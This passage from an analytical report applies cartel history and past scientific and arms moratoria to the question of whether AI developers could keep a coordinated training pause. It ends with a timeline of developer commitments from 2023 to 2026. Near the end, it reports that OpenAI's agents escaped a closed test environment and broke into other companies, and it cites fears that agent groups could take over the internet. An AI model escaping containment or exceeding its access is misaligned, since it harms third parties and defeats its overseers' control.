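Secret cheating, which Stigler considered the main danger, ended only three of the 50 cartels in the case studies. This may be partly because companies that cannot detect cheating seldom form a cartel. Disputes over terms, such as each member's share of the market, ended about a quarter of the 50. Even if AI developers solved the problem of inspections, they would still have to agree on how much each would hold back, and renegotiate when circumstances changed.

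Outsiders can undo an agreement quickly even if every member complies. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the B6 cartel disbanded the following year. Developers that hadn't signed could undermine a long pause in the same way.

### What lasting cartels do about cheating

About 80% of the 81 recent cartels exchanged information on sales, production or prices, but they rarely shared information on costs. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that members recognise the drawbacks of sharing cost information, which Athey and Bagwell's theory of rigid market shares also predicts. Cartels therefore offer little evidence that developers could get one another to reveal their pause costs, but they show that companies can run a cartel without knowing one another's costs.

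Many cartels chose terms that made breaches easy to detect. Four in five assigned territories or customers to particular members. Hoffmann-La Roche, the largest producer of vitamin B2, could monitor its Japanese partner through official export figures because no other member produced the vitamin in Japan. AI developers could similarly agree to train large models only at a few declared sites, so that a large training run anywhere else would be a breach, whatever its purpose.

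A third of the cartels had rules for compensating members that sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that had sold well above its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such rules were significantly less likely to break up on their own. About a fifth of the sample retaliated against cheating, and those cartels were significantly more likely to break up on their own.

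This doesn't prove that compensation holds cartels together or that retaliation destroys them, because members that trust each other may find it easier to agree on compensation, and those already quarrelling are more likely to retaliate. Zhou tries to correct for this kind of selection in a study of 135 cartels that the European Commission discovered. In a simple comparison, cartels that combined information exchange with payments between members did not last significantly longer than others. After the correction, the results were consistent with the combination making cartels last longer.

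The running example suggests why compensation might work better than a race. Suppose a developer that restarts training must then pause for one period while its rival trains, after which the joint pause resumes. This penalty lowers the developer's payoff for that period by 8, from 10 − c to 2 − c. It deters a breach when 8δ ≥ 2 + c, the same condition as for a permanent race. When that condition holds, the developer also prefers accepting the penalty to delaying it by racing for another period.

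With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, one period of compensation, during which the rival trains alone, is enough to deter a developer with any pause cost up to 5.2. A race has to last four periods to deter a developer with a cost of 4. Compensation also lets the pause continue after a false alarm. But no developer would accept this penalty if its rival could win outright during that period.

A cartel member in financial trouble may ignore any future penalty. Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels were more likely to break up when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Market interest rates had no significant effect in that sample. However, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, their study of more than 500 American cartels, finds that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high. Both results fit the theory that impatience weakens cooperation, though they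 differ on which measure of impatience matters. A developer that couldn't meet its payments for compute might break a pause even if its δ was high when it signed.

### Price wars on the railways

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. The members agreed on official rates and on each company's share of the traffic, but discounts to individual customers were private. A railway could see from weekly reports that it had lost traffic, but it couldn't tell whether a rival had secretly cut its rates or been luckier. Green and Porter's theory predicts occasional price wars in these conditions even if nobody cheats.

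Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways switched between cooperation and price wars, or whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain prices. Levenstein and Suslow consider the evidence for switching fairly conclusive.

The reasons for the switches are less certain. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) compares Green and Porter's theory with one in which a cartel has to lower its price when demand is high, because cheating is most profitable then. He finds some support for Green and Porter. The economic historian Paul MacAvoy argued instead that the railway cartels failed because they couldn't stop their members from cheating.

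Some of the price cuts may have been responses to seasonal competition from ships, rather than punishment or cheating. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways once the ice had melted. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, a working paper, finds that the approach of the lakes' opening helps to explain when the cartel lowered its rates, as do unexpected changes in demand and the arrival of new railways.

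Economists still disagree about these events more than a century later, even though they have weekly data. AI developers would have only weeks to interpret a rival's unexpected restart of training.

The committee was the least stable of the cartels in nineteen industries that Levenstein and Suslow compare, with three spells of cooperation that lasted 1.7 years on average. The railways' debts may have been partly responsible. *The JEC Revisited* contrasts the railways with the express delivery companies of the period, which had no comparable debts and whose cartel never broke down. But the two industries differed in other ways, so this comparison can't establish how much debt mattered. Many historians see the railways' repeated failures as one reason Congress created a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887.

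### How sugar refiners handled small breaches

From 1928, companies that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States belonged to a trade association called the Sugar Institute. It had a code of ethics that made price cuts easier to detect, but according to Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, it never fixed prices, production quotas or market shares.

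Before the code, a sugar refiner could have hidden a discount in its terms for storage, delivery or payment. Rivals would have seen the announced price but not what the customer really paid. The code standardised these terms, which left refiners fewer ways to cut prices secretly.

Members met weekly to interpret the rules and add new ones, because no code could anticipate every case and they kept finding new ways to cheat. Genesove and Mullin report in *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (2001) that the meetings also kept members from mistaking innocent actions for cheating. An accused company could dispute the facts or argue that its conduct made sense for another reason.

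When the members concluded that someone had cheated, they mostly ignored the breach or matched it, and outside the South they did not return to full competition. Genesove and Mullin attribute this restraint partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents. Cheating did not end the Institute, which lasted until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936.

Developers that agreed to pause would need a forum for settling similar questions. Suppose one of them retrains part of an existing model to fix a security flaw, and this also makes the model better at programming. Rivals could reasonably disagree about whether that breaks a ban on capability research. The Sugar Institute's experience suggests that even a careful definition of the banned work would need regular revision. If developers treated every disputed case as a betrayal, the pause would probably not last long.

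Refiners could be lenient because a hidden discount won only some sales, which rivals could win back by matching it. A developer that slightly breaches a pause may keep what it has learned. The others could match it by training a similar amount, but if they did so every time, the pause would gradually give way to competition at a slower pace.

### OPEC and self-reported reserves

OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, is the best-known group that limits its members' output. Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of their study because its members are governments, which have political aims as well as commercial ones. But OPEC has long faced the problem of basing limits on information its members report about themselves.

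OPEC introduced production quotas in 1982. Members argued for larger quotas partly by citing their oil reserves and production capacity, which outsiders had little way to check. Over the rest of the decade, several members reported enormous increases in their reserves without matching discoveries.

| Country | Reported reserves before the increase, billion barrels | Reported reserves after the increase, billion barrels |
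|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About 33 | About 98 |
| Iran | About 49 | About 93 |
| Saudi Arabia | About 170 | About 260 |

Some of these increases may have been justified, because the Western companies that previously ran the oilfields may have estimated cautiously. But competition for quotas gave every member a reason to report a high figure, and once one did, the others risked getting a smaller share if they didn't follow. AI developers would have a similar reason to exaggerate their planned training or usable compute if an agreement set each limit as a percentage of those figures.

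Production is easier to check than reserves because tankers have to carry the oil away, and OPEC compares its members' reports with outside estimates. Members have still often exceeded their quotas. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia made up for the excess by cutting its own production, from nearly 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in mid-1985. It then raised its output again, and the oil price more than halved within months. Members agreed on new limits before the end of 1986.

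A leading developer might tolerate its rivals' breaches in the same way for a while, but each breach would shrink its lead. Saudi Arabia could also restore its position by pumping oil it had left in the ground, whereas a developer that had fallen behind might not catch up.

Outside audits can replace self-reporting, but participants can still reject the results. In 2023, OPEC and its allies asked three consulting companies to assess some members' production capacity. Angola rejected the lower quota that followed and left the organisation. A developer that thought an auditor had underestimated its needs could leave a voluntary pause just as easily.

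### Carmakers that held back cleaner exhausts

Most cartels raise prices, but some have delayed a technology, as a pause would. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing air pollution controls for cars. Time reported that the government had encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution, but now claimed they had used this cooperation to hold the technology back.

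An agreement to share every advance can slow development even if no company agrees to slow down. Under a 1955 agreement, the carmakers shared their patents on pollution controls for free, so a company that invented a better device gained no lead over the rest. In the research model from the discussion of joint projects, when companies choose their research separately, raising the share of results that reaches a rival from 20% to 100% cuts each company's research from 2.6 to 1.4.

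Only the carmakers knew how soon they could fit exhaust controls to their cars. In the early 1960s, they told California that the controls would not be ready until their 1967 models. In 1964, the state approved four devices made by other companies, which meant that new cars would have to have controls a year earlier. It then turned out that the carmakers could fit their own devices to their 1966 models. The outside suppliers had revealed how soon the carmakers could act, which no inspection of the agreement's members had done.

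The government had decided against criminal charges, according to Nader's *Smelly Business*, and settled the civil case in 1969 after eight months of negotiation. The carmakers paid no fine, and the case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the government's account was correct. ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981) explains that the settlement prohibited the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators on emission standards. Private plaintiffs also sued for triple damages, and fifteen states asked the Supreme Court to hear their own case, but it declined in 1972.

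European regulators judged a similar agreement more harshly half a century later. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust better, but it required a larger tank or more frequent refills.

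The European Commission found that from June 2009 to October 2014 the companies coordinated the size of their cars' AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills, and shared an understanding of average AdBlue use. Each could therefore be confident that the others would not try to clean their exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so was available. The case was separate from the scandal over software that cheated emissions tests.

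The agreement had ended three years before the Commission searched the companies' offices in 2017. Daimler had revealed the agreement and so avoided a fine of about €727 million. In July 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. It had never before penalised a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It also told the companies they could lawfully cooperate on some related matters, such as a standard opening for filling the AdBlue tank.

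The two cases show that rivals can hold back a technology for years, but holding back was unusually easy for the carmakers because few customers would have paid much extra for cleaner exhaust and leaving out equipment saved money. In the running example, this saving would be a negative pause cost. A company that saved 1.5 in each period by holding back would keep the agreement at any δ above about 0.06. If it saved more than 2, it would hold back even without an agreement.

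The carmakers probably had more to fear from regulators than from losing customers to each other. A company that fitted a much better device would have shown that stricter standards were practical for everyone. AI developers are in a different position because their customers want more capable models.

### Where a pause differs from a cartel

A cartel's members can see their higher profits in their accounts every month. Developers in a pause would be giving up revenue to reduce the risk of a disaster that might never have happened. If two years passed safely, one developer might conclude that the pause had worked and another that it had been unnecessary. A dispute about the size of the danger could therefore break up a pause by itself, even if nobody had cheated. But fear of a shared disaster can also restrain developers, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, while a company that undercuts a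 cartel faces no such danger.

Many older cartels sold all their goods through a joint agency, which left members with no prices of their own to cut secretly. Seven of the nineteen industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies had such an agency, and most of the seven were among the more successful. Modern cartels avoid joint agencies because these attract the authorities' attention. If competition law allowed a pause, developers could openly use a similar arrangement and run all their large training jobs in a jointly operated data centre.

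Outright wins are harder to find in the history of cartels. A company that cheats a cartel usually gains some months of extra sales and then faces the same rivals again. The nearest equivalent is a cartel where the other members suddenly lose the power to retaliate. Before the First World War, the American company Dow Chemical and a group of German producers had divided the world bromine market. When the war stopped the Germans from exporting, Dow realised they could no longer punish it and began selling in their regions.

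Cartels can also try again after a failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894. They learned from its weaknesses and in 1906 set up another that lasted fifty years. AI developers might also learn from a failed pause, as long as none had gained a decisive lead in the meantime.

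## What scientific moratoria and arms limits show

Governments and scientists have sometimes restrained themselves because they feared what a technology might do. This is closer to what AI developers have proposed than a cartel is, since cartel members restrict output to make money. In two of the best-known cases the rivals were states, and in the other two they were research laboratories.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

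Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and public fear of radioactive fallout grew. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace what followed through declassified American documents. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year if the other two did the same. The offer was conditional, like the promises AI developers have made, and no treaty backed it. All three countries carried out last-minute tests that September and October, then stopped.

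American officials had private reasons to think they would lose little by stopping. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had advised that the United States should be ahead in nearly all sizes of weapon by the end of 1958. That November, Bethe told the acting secretary of state that the country already had weapons of "every type in every yield". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew that his side was behind, and later wrote that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The side that lost more by pausing therefore also had more to lose from inspection, the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

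The three governments never agreed on inspections. Experts from both sides concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But an underground test can look like a small earthquake, and inspectors would have to visit the site to tell them apart. In 1960 the Western governments wanted about 20 visits a year to Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. Meanwhile, each government relied on its own instruments and spies.

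Part of this dispute rested on a mistake. American data from late 1958 seemed to show that far more earthquakes resembled explosions than the experts had thought, so inspectors would need to make many more visits. Soviet negotiators rightly rejected the new figures. The US Air Force office behind the estimate had greatly overstated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that it took years for anyone to find the error. Developers could have the same problem if only some of them could see an auditor's methods.

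The moratorium covered explosions but not preparations. A government could design bombs, build them and get a test site ready without breaking its promise or registering on a seismograph. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, later recalled Khrushchev telling weapons scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. American intelligence learned of Moscow's announcement of the resumption before it was broadcast, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, but the first explosion came less than two days later.

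| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 August 1961 | The US Air Force disbands its atmospheric testing unit |
| 30 August, evening in Washington | The Soviet Union announces that it will resume testing |
| 1 September | First Soviet test |
| 5 September | After a third Soviet test, President Kennedy orders underground tests |
| 15 September | First American test, underground and very small |
| 30 October | The Soviet Union explodes a bomb of about 50 megatons |
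| 25 April 1962 | The United States resumes atmospheric testing |

Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* reports Kennedy's complaint that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". The pace of the Soviet tests supports him, because no country could have arranged dozens of them, including the largest explosion in history, in a few weeks. Kennedy wanted the first American test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, but his officials couldn't arrange a large test in time. The United States took almost eight months to begin atmospheric tests, partly because Kennedy worried about foreign opinion and put off the decision.

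The United States was also close to resuming tests. Eisenhower had declared the country free to resume at the end of 1959, though it continued to hold back voluntarily. In July 1961 Kennedy approved preparations for tests no earlier than 1962, and in early August he told his advisers that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon". It is therefore debatable how much of a commitment remained when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

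### Why the moratorium ended

Accounts differ on the reasons for Khrushchev's decision. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023) attributes it to the deadlock over inspecting underground explosions. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* attributes it mainly to pressure from weapons establishments and the political tension that peaked when the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961. Burr and Montford also cite the Berlin crisis and pressure on Khrushchev from his military.

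People at the time also disagreed about why the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Soviet announcement cited the crisis over Germany, which the American government called a pretext in a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project. A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and the greater number of American tests. Officials in Washington thought that the Soviet military wanted lighter warheads and missile defences, and that Khrushchev hoped to intimidate the West.

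The Berlin crisis explains when the Soviet Union resumed testing better than the deadlock over inspections, which had lasted for most of the moratorium and so can't explain the timing alone. The crisis doesn't explain why Soviet scientists had so much they wanted to test. The most likely reason is that the Soviet Union was behind when testing stopped. If so, better inspections might not have saved the moratorium, because the Soviet Union would still have lost as much by waiting.

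In 1963 the three governments signed a narrower treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' explosions without sending inspectors, but allowed underground tests. All three then stopped testing in the atmosphere, while France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests for years. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development, because underground testing became routine.

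### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the main naval powers were planning battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and a navy could usually build one only to replace a ship that had served for 20 years.

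The ratio depended on how little Japan would accept. Its delegates asked for 70% of American strength, but American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and learned that their government would settle for 60% if it had to. The American negotiators held out for 60%, and Japan agreed after the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. Espionage thus solved the problem of private information, at least for the Americans. It may also have made the agreement less durable, because the terms were close to the worst Japan would accept and many of its naval officers resented them from the start.

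The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, and the governments told one another when they began a replacement. The number of ships was easier to check than their tonnage. Italy built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit for that class, and Britain found out when one of them, the *Gorizia*, put in at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

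The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and it left destroyers and submarines almost entirely unrestricted. Navies responded by building cruisers up to the permitted size. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this in 1927, when France and Italy stayed away and Britain and the United States couldn't agree on cruisers. Britain, Japan and the United States accepted limits on all three classes only in 1930, eight years after the treaty. A cap on the size of training runs might similarly push developers towards better algorithms, or towards using more compute each time a model answers a question.

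Japan's view of the treaty changed with its politics. Its navy had split into a Treaty Faction, which supported the limits, and a Fleet Faction, which wanted parity with the United States. By 1934 the Fleet Faction was winning, and that December Japan gave the required two years' notice. The limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan began building the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built, in November 1937 and finished it in December 1941.

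Japan's rivals therefore had seven years between its notice and the finished ship, while Kennedy had less than two days' warning. Japan hid the *Yamato*'s true size, but its rivals knew the limits were ending and had time to build their own battleships.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In 1971, Paul Berg's biochemistry laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The experiment would have used recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. A scientist at another institution objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg's group did not go ahead with the experiment.

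Berg's group held back alone, which put it at a disadvantage. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, helped find an easy way to join DNA and used it in 1972 to make the molecules that had raised concern, but she destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer then used the published technique on less worrying genes and became the recognised inventors of gene cloning. Another of Berg's students worked with them on a crucial experiment without telling Berg.

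The collective pause began in July 1974, when Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes these as giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The letter also called for a conference to assess the risks. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume under strict safety rules.

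Only each laboratory knew which experiments it had ready and how close it was to a result. Many scientists protested against the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, yet Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that it was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase. The claim is hard to verify because nobody inspected the laboratories, and Berg had organised the moratorium himself. But it is plausible, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, funded most of the work and could withhold its money. Scientists also earn credit mainly by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. An AI developer, by contrast, could train a model and profit from using it internally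 without telling anyone.

Commercial stakes existed, though they were lower than in AI. Cohen reported the invention to Stanford's licensing office a month before he signed the letter, and the university applied for a patent in November 1974, during the moratorium. The letter covered experiments, not patents, so this broke no rule. Few researchers knew about the application, and Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

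Compliance weakened once companies were racing to produce human insulin. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The group discovered the breach on 4 February but continued working with the material for about a month, and the university investigated only after rumours spread. Yi also describes how Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, lawfully avoided the rules by building its insulin gene artificially, because the rules mainly covered natural DNA.

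Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well for later controversies, partly because economic self-interest so often complicates them.

### H5N1 influenza, 2012 to 2013

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States and Japan each altered the virus to pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US government funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. An American advisory board urged journals to remove details that could help someone misuse the work.

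In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop all research that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains that they planned to pause for 60 days to allow time for public discussion. They extended the pause and ended it after a year.

The two teams probably gave up less than it seems. They had already finished the disputed experiments and submitted their papers, and in March 2012 the advisory board reversed its advice and recommended publishing both. The pause delayed their next experiments, but both teams kept their discoveries. AI developers would find it hardest to stop just before a large training run, when they don't yet have its results.

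As with the DNA moratorium, no inspectors checked the laboratories, and the researchers depended heavily on public money. The NIH spent $261 million on influenza research in 2007, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Near the end of the pause, the agency drafted rules for deciding which of these experiments to fund, and it issued them a month after the pause ended. By then, some researchers had argued that a few countries already met the conditions for restarting.

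The pause lasted six times as long as planned because the researchers had tied its end to an unresolved public debate. A laboratory with continuing grants could tolerate the delay, but a developer that expected to lose six weeks of sales and lost nine months' worth would be under far more pressure to leave the agreement.

### Which features AI developers share

| Case | Length | How rivals could check | How it ended |
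|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 2 years 10 months | Instruments and spies | The Soviet Union resumed within two days of announcing it |
| Battleships | Nearly 15 years | Visible shipyards and official notices | Japan left after two years' notice |
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Publications; the main funder had leverage | A planned conference replaced it with safety rules |
| H5N1 influenza | 1 year | Publications; the main funder had leverage | The researchers ended it as funding rules took shape |

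Four famous cases can't prove what makes restraint last, partly because proposals that nobody joined are easily forgotten. How long an agreement lasted is also a poor measure of its success. In both scientific moratoria, researchers stopped for months because they only needed time to write rules, and no laboratory openly withdrew. The naval limits lasted far longer but shifted the rivalry elsewhere.

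The longest-lasting limits, on battleships and later on atmospheric nuclear tests, covered things that rivals could observe for themselves. Rivals can partly observe large training runs, but developers can continue research on better methods in secret, as states could when preparing for a bomb test.

Battleships also had the advantage of being slow to build. A developer that keeps its chips, staff and plans during a pause is closer to the position of the Soviet Union in August 1961. Requiring notice before a restart would help only if rivals could also detect a developer that restarted early.

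There are few frontier developers, as there were few naval powers and H5N1 teams, but no single funder has as much influence over them as the NIH has over biologists. They get their money from investors and customers, who often want them to go faster. Even in biology, Epstein notes, the later American rules on dangerous viruses apply only to government-funded research, and extending them to private laboratories would take new regulations or a new law.

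## What AI developers promised and did, 2023 to 2026

No funder can make AI developers stop, so their restraint so far has been voluntary. Developers have acted or made promises unilaterally, regardless of what their rivals did. They have also made conditional promises, which depend on what rivals do, and agreements, in which several companies commit to the same thing. As far as outsiders can tell, only unilateral acts have delayed any work.

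| Date | Step | Kind | Work it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | An open letter asks for a six-month pause | Appeal | None known |
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind | Unilateral promise | None known |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise to stop at limits they set themselves | Agreement without penalties | None known |
| October 2024 | Anthropic says it may lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | Conditional promise | None |
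| April 2025 | OpenAI says it may relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | Conditional promise | None |
| February 2026 | Anthropic limits its pause promise to times when it has a significant lead | Conditional promise | None |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | Unilateral act | Sales of a finished model |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Unilateral act | About two weeks of training |
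| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic promises to admit evaluators, and OpenAI follows | Unilateral promises | None |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI pauses again | Unilateral act | 11 days of training |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Agreement without legal force | None |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic delays its next model | Unilateral act | At least six weeks of pretraining |

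### The 2023 letter and the first safety frameworks

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and it called for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers wouldn't agree. None of the leading developers announced a pause.

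Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated xAI, which went on to compete with OpenAI. He gave up little by signing, and rivals could not tell from his signature whether he would pause training. In April, Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI could therefore have promised a short pause without giving up much, but the promise would not have shown whether it would pause when a large training run was ready to start.

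In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't carry out cyberattacks or deceive people to any significant degree, so he doubts that researchers could have used the extra time to learn how to prevent either. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now, because current models have these abilities and researchers can study them.

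Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability, with a new organisation to back the agreement, and that companies could start following some of that organisation's rules voluntarily. OpenAI didn't name a rate or promise to keep to one.

Anthropic made a firmer promise that September. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic ran the capability tests itself and could rewrite the policy.

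Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes one such change. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs, by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Careful readers could find the change in a marked-up copy Anthropic had published, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

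In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is probably the closest developers have come to a joint promise to stop. However, each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and none faced a penalty for continuing.

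### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers also made their safety frameworks partly conditional on what rivals did. In its revised policy of October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. In 2025, Google said that whether it adopted its own safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

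These clauses are a little like the trigger strategy, which deters rivals because they know what will set it off and what will follow. But a rival can't tell which release would lead OpenAI to relax its safeguards, or by how much. The clauses also make a careful developer's promise depend on its least careful rival. If each of four rivals independently had a 10% chance of releasing such a system in a year, the chance that at least one did would be 34%.

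At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wanted slower progress but cited competition from China. He was confident that he and Hassabis could reach an agreement if they were the only two competing. These were at most conditional promises, and the conditions were so far from being met that neither man risked having to act.

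In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A developer with a long lead loses least by waiting, so the remaining promise applies mainly when a pause would do the company little harm. Outsiders can't easily tell when the promise applies, because they can compare released models but not those still in development.

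That same month, however, Anthropic began to hold back a finished model, Mythos. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company held it until June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Axios reports that Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

The Mythos delay is better evidence of willingness to hold back than anything in the scaling policy, because Anthropic had a lead and a model ready to sell. But a company that cared only about profit might also have waited, since releasing a powerful hacking tool could have led to lawsuits or government action. Anthropic could still use the model internally in the meantime, so it gave up sales but didn't have to stop its research.

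On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. That month it also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same.

### The employees' petition and OpenAI's first pause

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared the same month. It asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, but didn't commit any company to slow down. OpenAI helped shape the wording, so its staff probably risked little by signing.

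Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, which draws on Reuters, describes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who want their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also suggested that leading developers should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they needed one to gain confidence in their safety measures. The article cites deep distrust between Altman and Amodei as a practical obstacle. In the running example, that kind of distrust can prevent a pause even between two developers whose costs are low enough that both would keep to it.

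OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

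This pause is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would pause jointly with other developers. Its own agents had just attacked other companies, and continuing without repairs could have led to more attacks and lawsuits, so even a developer reluctant to pause would probably have stopped. Under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, a developer also has to stop when a rival's model fails, even if its own models seem safe.

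### Amodei's plan and the embedded evaluators

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

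1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

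Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other developers did, and Huamani and Chan report that Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would follow. The rest of the plan is conditional. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will host evaluators even if no other developer does, but that the other steps must apply across the industry.

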